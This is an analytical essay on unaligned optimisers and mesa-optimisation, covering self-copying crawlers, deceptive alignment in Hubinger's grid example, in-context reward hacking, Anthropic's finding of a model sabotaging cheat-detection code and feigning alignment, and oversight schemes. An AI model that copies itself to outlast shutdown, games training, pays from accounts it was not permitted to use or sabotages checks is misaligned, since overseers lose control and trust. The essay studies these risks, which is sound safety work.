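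A crawler with a fixed ranking rule can do little harm beyond returning the wrong pages. A commenter on *Subsystem Alignment*, nostalgebraist, described a model at their workplace that only selects items to show a user. The commenter argued that even a superhuman AI in its place could do little damage, because its output would be so limited. David Manheim, who has written on Goodhart's law with Garrabrant, replied that the agent still can't pass on its full objective, however capable the helper is. That is true, but with this crawler the result is a worse report, and how much worse depends on how far the agent trusts the list of pages.

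Now let the crawler learn, so that pages similar to those the agent cited rank higher next time. If the agent tends to cite pages with confident round figures, the crawler will supply more of them, whether or not the figures are right. Its ranking now follows what the agent accepts, which is the "convince the wider system" problem again. If its choice of pages also changes what the agent searches for later, learning could favour pages that make the agent easier to satisfy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* raises this danger for recommendation systems on social networks, which can make their users' behaviour more addictive. Such a crawler still needs no plan. (Whether training could give it one is a separate matter.)

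A crawler that plans and can act on websites might make a copy of itself that keeps running after the agent stops the original. Suppose its objective is the number of high-scoring pages it returns, it finds 40 an hour, and the agent will stop it after two hours. Crawling the whole time returns 80 pages. If it spends the first half hour setting up a copy of itself on a free hosting account, the two find 120 pages in the same two hours. If the copy runs for a day after the agent stops the original, and its pages still count, it adds another 960. The crawler picks the plan with the copy because it has the highest total, just as it would pick a faster route through a website.

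At this step, a process acquires reasons to persist and gain resources. For this to happen, it has to choose actions by their predicted effects, those effects have to include how long it runs or how much computing power it has, and its objective has to count the resulting gains. Even a crawler with a perfect measure of page quality would have the same reason to set up the copy. With a bad proxy, the extra computing power goes into finding pages that nobody needs. The crawler could also raise scores directly. If the score counts links, it could post links to mediocre pages, raising their rank without improving them.

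Shah's limits work here, but each covers only part of the problem. If pages found after the deadline don't count, running the copy for another day adds nothing to the total, but making the copy still raises the total from 80 to 120, so the crawler's objective still favours making it. Blocking account registration prevents that particular plan, but someone has to anticipate the plan first.

### Managed and unmanaged subprocesses

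Suppose someone wants caffeine and decides on coffee, but the machine is broken and there is tea in the cupboard. If a separate process inside them were responsible for getting coffee, it should now stop, rather than push them to walk to the nearest café or prevent them from making tea. A managed subprocess works within limits its parent sets and gives up its goal when the parent no longer needs it, while an unmanaged one keeps pursuing the goal by any means available. There are many degrees between the two.

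Managing a crawler means giving it a budget, a list of permitted actions and an off switch, and recording what it does. However, a rule that blocks one bad plan usually blocks some good ones too. One could instead choose a helper that reliably tells the truth and stops when asked, and manage it less, but then someone has to establish that it reliably does both.

Management also fails if the helper becomes much more capable than its manager. Demski and Garrabrant say a design should have "robustness to relative scale", meaning that it should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. They imagine an agent with one part that keeps its beliefs accurate and another that uses those beliefs to see how well its actions are going. If the acting part becomes far more capable, it may do better by making the other part believe its actions are succeeding than by actually succeeding. They acknowledge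 that it isn't very realistic to treat the two parts as separate agents with their own goals. When a reader asked how the belief-keeping part could be too strong, Garrabrant described it seizing control to make the world more predictable, but added that such a system would be much more likely to "go off in a random direction".

*Embedded Agency* advises that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own parts unless it has a strong account of why it always can. In the research system Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent, Claude Opus 4, was more capable than its helpers, which ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. But it couldn't steer them while they worked, because it had to wait for each batch to finish.

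### A script that calls the model again

Unlike the planning crawler, which had an objective from the start, the text predictor in Veedrac's story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* has no goals of its own, no memory between calls and perhaps ten seconds' worth of thought in each. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

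In the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had. The script might crash, or place a dozen unwanted orders. Or one call to the model might detect that the pieces are badly coordinated and write code to fix that. Later calls might add error handling, spread to other machines and keep a shared database, until one branch shuts the others down and the system is an effective optimiser for paperclips. The predictor wrote the script because starting an agent happened to be a good answer to the question, not because it wished to become an agent.

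The story is fiction, and its later steps require a long run of generated code to work on a system that blocks none of it. The early step is now ordinary, since agents routinely run model-written code. Veedrac's claim about where the danger comes from also holds up, at least as a possibility. The running script fits the definition of an unaligned optimiser, since it generates options and pursues paperclips without regard to anything else the user cares about. The predictor doesn't fit it, because nothing in the story requires the predictor to search for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Someone who examined only the predictor would therefore find no bad objective. The best place to intervene is the line of the script that runs the generated code.

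### Runaway searches in practice

Anthropic's multi-agent system does better partly because it searches more. It uses about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Developers therefore have a good reason to run larger searches, which put more optimisation pressure on whatever proxy guides them.

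Early versions of Anthropic's agent system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question or searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic reports nothing to suggest that any sub-agent predicted being stopped and acted to prevent it, though these failures look like a process gathering resources and refusing to stop. Starting 50 sub-agents was wasteful, and searching endlessly with no rule for giving up was an error. Anthropic then added limits to the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research.

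Some errors came from how the lead agent delegated tasks. When its instruction was as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Each did a reasonable version of a badly described task. The early agents' preference for content farms is closer to unaligned optimisation, because a selection process consistently favoured the wrong sources, though that process was at most the trivial kind of optimiser, one that only ranks.

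### Optimisation that appears during use

Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studied agents whose model weights stay fixed during a run but whose earlier outputs affect what they see next. Pan says a run shows optimisation if the proxy $R$ is higher at the end than at the start, $R(w_0) < R(w_n)$, where $w_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$. If $S$, a measure of harmful side effects, also rises, Pan calls this in-context reward hacking. Because this definition is based on results, it can apply to a process that never compares options.

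In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories. In each round, GPT-3.5 judged whether the new tweet was more engaging than the previous one, and the winner became the starting point for the next round. Over about ten rounds, the tweets became more engaging and, according to a standard automatic classifier, more toxic. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Among three Claude 3 models, the effect was stronger in the larger ones. Average toxicity remained low, at around 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

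This counts as unaligned optimisation because the loop generates candidates, scores them for engagement and keeps the better one, while a publisher wants more than engagement. The optimisation happens in the loop and not necessarily inside the model. The crawler has the same problem, but this loop generates its own candidates and builds each round on the last winner.

Pan also tested agents on 144 simulated tasks in which tools sometimes returned errors. In one run, GPT-3.5 had to send a payment from an account that held too little money. It tried to add funds, failed, listed the user's other accounts and paid from one of those without asking. Agents' violations were generally more serious after more errors. That could be because the riskiest actions come late in a task, but GPT-3.5 also committed more violations on the same tasks when errors were made more likely.

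All of this took place in simulations where language models judged both the engagement and the violations, and the agents ran on models that are now several generations old. The payment is harder to classify than the tweets because GPT-3.5 may not have been an optimiser in the strict sense. It tried one approach after another until something worked, and the transcript doesn't show it comparing them. But it treated the missing permission as another obstacle to paying the bill, and a planning crawler with the same objective would also have tried the other account.

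## How training can produce an optimiser nobody asked for

In Pan's tweet experiment, the optimiser was a loop that a researcher had written. Training might also build an optimiser into a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this could well happen in systems more advanced than those of the time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Varied tasks favour a network that searches for answers over one that has memorised them.
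2. Training prefers compact solutions.
3. Search is a compact solution.
4. Training determines how the network behaves on the training data, but not which objective produces that behaviour.

The first three are reasons to expect an optimiser, and the last is a reason to worry about its objective. Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical arguments rather than examples, and described their work as speculative.

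### A budget for optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization* measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking the best of 1,024 plans takes ten bits. A training run supplies a total of $P$ bits, roughly proportional to its number of steps. These can go towards tuning the network's responses directly, or towards building a search into the network that then does $x$ bits of optimisation in every situation it meets. Building that search takes $f(x)$ bits.

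Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has to divide its direct tuning among all of them, while a built-in search can put its full effort into whichever one has come up. If training maximises the total optimisation per situation, it chooses

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ open. Take $P = 10{,}000$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$.

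| Kinds of situation, $N$ | Best $x$ | Bits spent on building the search | Total bits per situation | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

With ten kinds of situation, a search is hardly worth building. With a thousand, it's worth the entire budget.

A real network can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers. If its search is limited to 8 bits (the best of 256 plans), the total in the last row falls from 100 to about 18, which is still more than 10. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy matters more. If the thousand situations belong to ten families, and one policy works throughout each family, then $N$ is 10 and the search is nearly useless again. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ depends on how finely one divides up the environment.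 For the research agent, a report on heat pumps and a report on mortgages need much the same skills, so $N$ is far below the number of topics. Variety pushes towards search in this model, but we can't tell from the model whether any actual training run has enough variety.

It also suggests that developers could make a learned optimiser less likely by supplying a search themselves, as with the research agent's search over draft plans. A second search learned in training would then improve performance less. Keeping each system's tasks narrow should have a similar effect.

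### Why a compact network might search

Memorising the route through a maze with 5,000 forks takes about 5,000 bits, one for each left or right turn. A program that can solve any maze might fit into 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits. A training procedure that selected strongly for short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if the training used only one maze.

It is less clear whether gradient descent favours simple algorithms. Networks do tend to fit simple functions to their data, even without a penalty for complexity. But Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on whether AI systems will scheme against their developers, complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about what "simplicity" means. Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down, but a network doesn't store its algorithm as code.

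Another obstacle is that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find a search algorithm only if the unfinished versions already help, and half a tree search may be useless. If Taufeeque and colleagues are right that the Sokoban network searches, training can sometimes overcome this obstacle. The chess network is a reason not to assume that it always will, because it learned to look ahead and score positions without reliably choosing the move it scored highest.

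### Right behaviour, wrong objective

Suppose that training does produce an optimiser. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for its behaviour, $O_{\text{base}}$ for the objective that training uses and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ for the one the network has learned. Then, idealising both as perfect optimisers,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

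Training scores only an agent's behaviour, so two learned objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded during training for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and a red chair, an agent with the second objective would go skilfully to the chair. They call this pseudo-alignment, where the agent's objective agrees with the rewarded one on the training data but not everywhere.

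The most familiar kind of unintended optimiser is proxy-aligned, meaning that the network has learned a stand-in for the training objective. Suppose training rewards a cleaning robot for clean floors. If the robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, it will clean well until it gets a chance to tip the dust back out and start again. If its objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner, it may discover that it can fill the vacuum faster with soil from a potted plant. Another robot might have the objective of minimising the amount of stuff in existence, and clean because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt. It behaves well only because of this mistake, so a better understanding of the world would make it behave worse.

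There are two reasons to expect proxies. The first is that a proxy saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary. The second is that a network may learn to pursue a proxy earlier in training. To pursue the real objective, it may need to learn both how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the objective, and learning the second is useless without the first.

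One remedy is to penalise a network for slow computation, which should discourage search because stored rules are quicker to apply. But if a search develops anyway, the same penalty makes it more likely to optimise for a proxy that is quick to compute.

### Deceptive alignment

The agent that goes to red things fails visibly as soon as it meets a blue door. An agent able to predict what its training rewards could hide a wrong objective much better. Hubinger and colleagues give an example on a small grid, where training rewards the agent for reaching corner A but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training corrects its objective, so it reaches B only once. An agent that can predict this will go to A in the first two episodes,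 which leaves its objective unchanged, and then to B in the other three.

They state three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The agent has an objective that extends across changes to its weights. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect its later objectives.
- The agent can model the fact that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
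- The agent expects the threat of modification to go away, either because training will end or because the agent can do something about it.

It is unclear why training would produce an objective that extends across changes to the weights. Hubinger and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the task requires planning across episodes. A research agent that writes one report at a time has no obvious need to plan this way, but one that maintains a project for months might.

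Knowledge of the training process seems much easier to acquire. An agent that forecasts technology stocks, for example, would read about current AI as part of its job. A language model has an even more direct source, since its training text includes descriptions of how companies train language models. The agent also only has to expect the threat to go away, even if that expectation is mistaken.

Hiding the end of training from the agent doesn't entirely remove the incentive. If the agent can't tell which episode it is in and always goes to B, it gets there once, because training then corrects it. If it instead goes to B at random, with a probability a little over one half each time, it gets there about 1.13 times on average. That gain is small, and developers would probably see the early defections.

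Once an agent behaves perfectly in training, there is little pressure left to correct its objective. People disagree about whether training would correct the objective before that point. A deceptive agent has to do extra work, because it must look out for chances to defect as well as do its task, though on a hard task this could be a small part of the total. It may also need to store less in its weights, since it can look up what its trainers want when it needs to know, whereas an aligned agent may have to carry a full description. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a later argument by Hubinger, concludes that deceptive models are simpler but slower than aligned ones and that gradient descent would favour them. It calls those claims "somewhat speculative", and they depend on the uncertain notion of simplicity above.

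### Counting objectives

People who expect training to produce the wrong objective often point out how many wrong ones there are. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general argument that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith applied this to schemers, which are models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn a high reward, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do so.

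Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Their example is a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Only a tiny fraction of the functions that fit those examples also add the other pairs correctly. By the counting argument, the network should therefore fail on nearly all new sums, but in practice such networks do generalise.

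Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training passed close to networks like these but reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like picking a network at random, and they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

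A commenter replied that the essay should have counted settings of the weights rather than functions, and that simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones. Counting this way predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody no longer works. Another commenter then asked what counting adds if simplicity explains the prediction.

Suppose each objective has a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits, and the intended objective takes 20 bits. A single wrong objective of 17 bits has eight times its weight, while a thousand wrong objectives of 30 bits each have about the same weight together as the intended one. The number of rivals therefore matters only in combination with their lengths, which nobody can currently measure in a real network. Belrose and Pope are right that the simple count proves nothing. But to support their 0.1%, they need a positive reason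 to think that training favours the intended objective. Generalising well on addition is only weak evidence of that, because a network's answers show whether it adds correctly, but a schemer also gives the right answers in training.

Their deeper objection is that it's a mistake to talk about an AI's "true goal". On their view, a network learns a collection of habits for different contexts, and a goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. We might learn little even from an explicit internal objective. They imagine a hospital system that has a language model propose $N$ plans for an operation, then picks the plan that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With a huge $N$, they say, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators.

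That seems right about this system, and it is a good reason not to assume that every internal score leads to grand plans. But the system is still an optimiser with a bad proxy, and its silly plan still fails a patient who needed the operation. Whether a system plots depends largely on what its proposals contain and whether its scoring accounts for their consequences in the world. A classifier trained on old hospital plans doesn't account for those consequences, but a capable agent's planning might.

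### No argument rules it out

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) argues that the core problem is that we "don't know how to rule out the presence of (misaligned) mesa-optimizers." A rich space of possible models contains some harmful optimisers. A powerful search keeps only the models that score extremely well, and some of the harmful ones will score that well. Training could therefore produce one, and we have no good upper bound on the probability. Demski complains that people instead treat the stories in Hubinger and colleagues' paper as the problem, and think they have solved it once they have blocked one of the stories.

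Demski argues that a harmful optimiser may be only slightly more complicated than a harmless model, even though it also has to represent the world and a goal. A model of a world full of people already has to represent goals and planning, and the optimiser could reuse that machinery. A short piece of added code might even be enough to turn any harmless model into a harmful one.

Penalising slow computation doesn't clearly help either. One standard measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time $t$ to its length $L$, giving $L + \log_2 t$, so doubling the running time adds one bit. A million steps add only about 20 bits, so the penalty still allows plenty of planning. A harsher penalty would allow less, but a system that runs for years, such as one for air traffic control, could spread a long calculation over its lifetime, doing a little at a time.

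Demski also considers a more promising method, in which the system makes a prediction only if, say, its hundred best hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks for more feedback. If at least one of the hundred is harmless and as accurate as the rest, a harmful hypothesis can only agree with it or prevent a prediction by disagreeing. But one has to be confident that the hundred include a harmless hypothesis this accurate, and Demski thinks the method's drawbacks make it much less appealing.

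His position, which came nearly three years before Belrose and Pope's essay, doesn't refute it, because he wants a proof that a bad outcome won't happen and they are estimating how likely one is. The lack of such a proof doesn't show that harmful optimisers are likely, but anyone who needs high confidence, for instance before giving a system control of something that can't be repaired, has to get it from somewhere other than the theory of training.

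### Can the smallest circuit contain a daemon?

Christiano posed a simplified version of the question about speed using Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that turn an input into an output. He asked whether the circuit with the fewest gates that performs some task well enough can contain a daemon, such as a process that does the task only because it expects to benefit later.

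He suspected that it couldn't. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well and always outputs "yes" in training, one could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The resulting circuit would be smaller and would never decide to stop predicting well.

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit for a range of tasks can be deceptive, because it might have to do some learning of its own. Suppose the circuit must classify images from a few labelled examples, with a different set of categories each time. It could store a separate solution for each set, but its size would then grow with the number of sets. If each stored solution takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes 10 million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 10,000 sets. The smallest circuit then trains a model on the examples and runs it. That inner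 model doesn't have to be small or fast. If the learning procedure finds a deceptive model for even one set of categories, the smallest circuit behaves deceptively on that set.

Critics doubted the assumption about learning. One commenter suggested that a set of very good rules, with a test to decide which applies, would usually beat learning from scratch, because people use machine learning when they don't know the rules, not because it is the fastest method. Hubinger replied that some families of problems are too large to handle this way, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. Another commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the fact that the circuit searches, or any particular property of deception. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.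 The argument therefore depends mostly on the informal case for expecting such a set of tasks to exist.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed another counterexample, in which a circuit has to predict a clever opponent's moves. The circuit must contain something that works like the opponent, and the opponent may deliberately play one way during training and differently afterwards.

None of this settles what happens in real networks, because gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest circuit, and a network's architecture largely fixes how much computation it does for each piece of text. But the result does show that making the outer system as small as possible wouldn't guarantee that everything it learns while running is safe.

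Christiano has a related argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a very short program can describe a whole universe with simple laws, and that such a universe may eventually contain intelligent beings. If they worked out that someone was using their universe to make predictions, they could make its output match the data for a while and then change it to suit themselves. Christiano says an attempt could carry little penalty, because making it with only 1% probability reduces its weight by just 7 bits. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* and the discussion beneath it object that these beings couldn't know which part of their universe produces the output, so their guesses would be no better than chance.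 Christiano answers that they could influence many possible outputs at once, and that describing the feed from one arbitrary camera also takes many bits. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the full scheme, so nobody inside a program could use it or simulate anyone who does. Even so, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who partly came round. Since no one can run Solomonoff induction, the argument has little bearing on neural networks, but it does give a reason to doubt that the shortest explanation of the data is always safe to rely on.

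### Yudkowsky's four conditions

Yudkowsky approached the matter as an engineering requirement. In Arbital's article on daemons, he asks that at least one of these conditions hold wherever a system applies optimisation pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and people know this reliably.
- The thing under optimisation is too limited to contain a daemon, however hard the system optimises it.
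- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid building separate reasoning systems by accident.
- The AI creates only sub-agents that share all its goals and safety properties, including its off switch.

The research agent's simple crawler passes easily. It can only rank pages, so no amount of optimisation will turn its list into a planner.

The article says that weak optimisation pressure seemed to protect all the systems of its time, except that it also requires people to know this. It's hard to say the same now of the network that drives the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found what they consider a learned optimiser in their tiny Sokoban network, and language models have thousands of times as many weights and undergo far more training. The agent also isn't limited in the required way. Yudkowsky's example of a safe system is a network with three layers and no loops, whereas an agent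 that reads its own earlier text, writes code and runs it can carry out almost any computation.

A sub-agent that runs on the same weights as the main agent probably shares many of its dispositions, and developers can give both the same off switch. This comes close to Yudkowsky's last condition, but a different prompt can lead the same network to pursue a different aim, as the semiconductor sub-agents did in a harmless way. If the main agent is itself unaligned, a faithful copy would be unaligned too. An agent may also be able to explain the problem of daemons and still write a script that becomes one. Present agents therefore meet one of the four conditions for their simplest helpers and roughly meet another for copies of themselves, but nobody can show that they meet any of the four for the network that training produced.

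A different proposal is that efficient agents will have daemons but will also develop defences against them, much as animals have immune systems. In this view, an agent is like a tree, with a main goal at the top and sub-agents with narrower goals below, and goals can become corrupted at every level. If daemons took over such an agent, they would need defences against daemons of their own, so the process should end with some agent whose defences work. Similarly, cancer can kill a whale but can't then run its body, so whales with good defences survive.

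These defences could use a lot of resources. If every level uses 10% more resources for security and the overheads multiply, a system with ten levels needs 2.6 times as many resources. Sceptics doubt that the problem arises in a well-built mind, since the parts of the human brain that handle vision do a great deal of processing and never seem to try to take over. Even a working immune system would not always help an overseer, because it protects the agent's existing objective from the agent's parts whether or not people wanted that objective.

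### Wrong goals in trained networks

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reports the clearest early experiment on learned goals. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. As in the example of the red doors, the agent kept its abilities but did not pursue the intended goal.

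As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out, moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin, which supports Belrose and Pope's view of how networks generalise. However, this fix helps only if someone has already thought of the difference between "coin" and "right-hand end". The experiment also doesn't show that the agent was an optimiser, since a set of reflexes for running right would produce the same behaviour.

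Anthropic studied something closer to a present-day agent in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it on real coding tasks where such cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but at about the same point in training it also began to misbehave in ways they had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed an intention to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

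Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

Of these results, this one gives the most reason to worry about deception, though it falls short of deceptive alignment as Hubinger and colleagues define it. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, and a model that reasons about hidden aims need not have a stable objective that persists as its weights change. The effect of the prompt also fits poorly with the idea that training rewards cheating and the network learns "get high scores" as its goal, because the rewards were the same with either prompt. It fits somewhat better with Belrose and Pope's view that a network learns whole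 patterns of behaviour from its training text, in which people who cheat often do other bad things as well. On either view, a fault that developers rewarded by accident in one kind of task led to sabotage in another, and the tests most like ordinary conversation missed it.

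## The argument for overseeing every part

A model that behaves well in chats may still sabotage code, and nobody can test an agent on every kind of task. An overseer therefore has reason to examine how an agent reaches its decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Christiano tried to build this oversight into Arthur, the approval-directed agent.

### Approving the steps as well as the result

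Suppose Hugh's approval governs only Arthur's final actions. Arthur still has to predict Hugh's ratings, and nothing in the design restricts how, so he may search for whatever would get the highest rating. Hugh tends to overrate good news. He would rate a sound outline for the heat-pump report at 0.8 and a cheerful but misleading one at 0.95, though he would give the misleading one only 0.3 if he saw what was wrong with it. A search for high ratings would therefore select the misleading outline, and a harder search would find Hugh's mistakes more reliably.

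Under internal approval-direction, Hugh's judgement also governs the steps. Write $s_t$ for the state of Arthur's work at step $t$, and $R(c \mid s_t)$ for the rating Hugh would give to doing computation $c$ at that point. Arthur then chooses

$$c_t = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}[R(c \mid s_t)]$$

Arthur's options might include drafting ten more outlines, checking the field studies, and looking for outlines that Hugh would overrate. The last leads to the highest-rated report, but Hugh would reject that step, so Arthur doesn't take it. Arthur may still come across a misleading outline by accident, and Hugh may still approve it. Christiano claims only that an agent of this kind wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings.

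IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about whether this is really a different kind of agent, since Arthur is still maximising something. One critic objected that the proposal only moves Hugh's errors down a level. This is partly right, because Hugh can misjudge steps as well as actions, and if Arthur compared millions of possible steps, he would find some that Hugh overrates. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than the process proposing the options, but even a stupid process will eventually propose something he misjudges if it searches long enough. Internal approval therefore needs a capable Hugh and a fairly short search at each step.

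It also helps if Hugh rates one action at a time. A long manipulative sequence could then succeed only if every action in it looked good to him on its own.

A similar dispute concerns agents in which one part proposes plans and another grades them. Critics say that this sets the parts against each other, because the proposer does best by finding plans that the grader overrates, and that the proposer should be built to aim for good plans instead. Defenders reply that people would then have to give the proposer exactly the right aim, and that a slightly wrong one would lead to the same problem. Internal approval-direction is meant to end the conflict inside the agent, but it doesn't remove the gap between what Hugh approves of and what is good.

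### The steps at the bottom

Arthur, the agent, can't check every step of his computation against what Hugh, his overseer, would approve of. Some steps, such as copying a number from one place in memory to another, must happen just because they are the program's next instruction. If Arthur first had to work out whether Hugh would approve of a copy, he would have to copy other numbers to do so, and those copies would need approval too.

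Christiano answers that goal-directed agents face the same regress. The programmer of a chess program chose its memory operations, or training produced a rule of thumb that usually helps, and the program runs without calculating whether each operation will help it win. Arthur can likewise follow a rule because Hugh would approve of his having it. Christiano gives an example from his own programming, a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label, and to request it when the prediction was uncertain. The model's choices would follow his approval, even though nobody had approved the individual computations inside it.

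This is a good answer if the unapproved steps are too simple to contain a plan. Copying a number is that simple, but a learned rule with a million weights may not be, since the Sokoban network is about that size. When gradient descent trains a network end to end, nobody chooses any of its steps. Christiano at first doubted that selecting systems for their behaviour alone could produce approval-directed agents, and later decided that it probably could. But a defender of the proposal conceded that internal approval isn't really relevant to systems built with present methods. An overseer of those systems has to inspect the steps that training has produced, because it is too late to choose them.

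### Five premises

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, criticised a plan that Christiano had developed from these ideas. The plan relies on amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by letting them split a question among many AI assistants and combine the answers. Christiano wrote replies into Yudkowsky's text, and the discussion continued in the comments. One comment, apparently also Christiano's, contains most of an argument that inspection would catch a part that had turned against its agent. Nobody in the exchange sets the argument out in full, but it needs five premises:

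1. A process that subverts its agent must compute how to do so.
2. People can inspect that computation in pieces.
3. The overseer is more capable than the process.
4. Inspecting what a search has found takes only easier searches than the search itself.
5. If no part of the agent does unaligned optimisation, the agent as a whole does none.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, an overseer who looks will find any part working against the agent. Finding none would be reassuring if premise 5 is also true.

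### Harm that needs no thought

Christiano writes that a daemon "has to actually think thoughts", including thoughts about how to subvert the system around it. The crawler that copies itself to a free hosting account is a good example. Its computation has to represent the account, when the agent will stop the crawler, and how many pages the copy would bring back. An inspector who found these representations would have little doubt about what they meant.

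But the crawler with a fixed ranking rule can also ruin the report, and it computes nothing about the agent. Even the crawler that learns from the agent's citations contains only a list of weights for different kinds of page, so someone who searched it for thoughts about deceiving the agent would find none.

Yudkowsky raises a related problem, which he calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose people train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to verify that the AI optimised the program only for that, and that the program doesn't also, in his example, use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano replies that training for X selects only for X, but may produce an optimiser for some other aim Y, and the system's outputs then serve both X and Y. If the hidden signal arises this way, some part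 of the system has computed how to send it, and premise 1 holds.

The premise therefore seems to hold for planned subversion but not for harm in general, so an overseer who accepts it still needs ordinary tests of the pages' quality.

### Taking a process apart

In the comment on daemons, Christiano considers people who arrive at a hypothesis about the world by mechanical calculation and keep it because it predicts well. They may be unable to break it into parts they understand, and it might contain an unaligned optimiser. He answers that they only have to find out whether it is doing problematic optimisation. If it contains reasoning about how to subvert the system, he suggests, they may be able to split up the work of understanding that reasoning, even when the rest of the hypothesis stays opaque.

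This is easy to believe for the planning crawler, at least if it writes its plans down, because an inspector could check one plan, one website or one form at a time. If the crawler is a trained network, the answer assumes that a dangerous thought can be split into meaningful parts more easily than the computation around it can. That might be true, because a plan to run on another machine has to refer to that machine somehow. But it depends on how networks store plans, and the attempts to find plans for rhymes in language models had mixed results even though the researchers knew what to look for.

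A second difficulty is that the inspectors may not understand the work they do together. In Christiano's scheme, many assistants each work on a small piece for a short time. Yudkowsky asks how any number of assistants could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks, if each ran for at most a day, began with only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. He expects that they could do it only by operating a machine that runs a program they don't understand. A commenter calls people in this position "human transistors". If inspection worked this way, the inspectors would be running a program that had not itself been examined.

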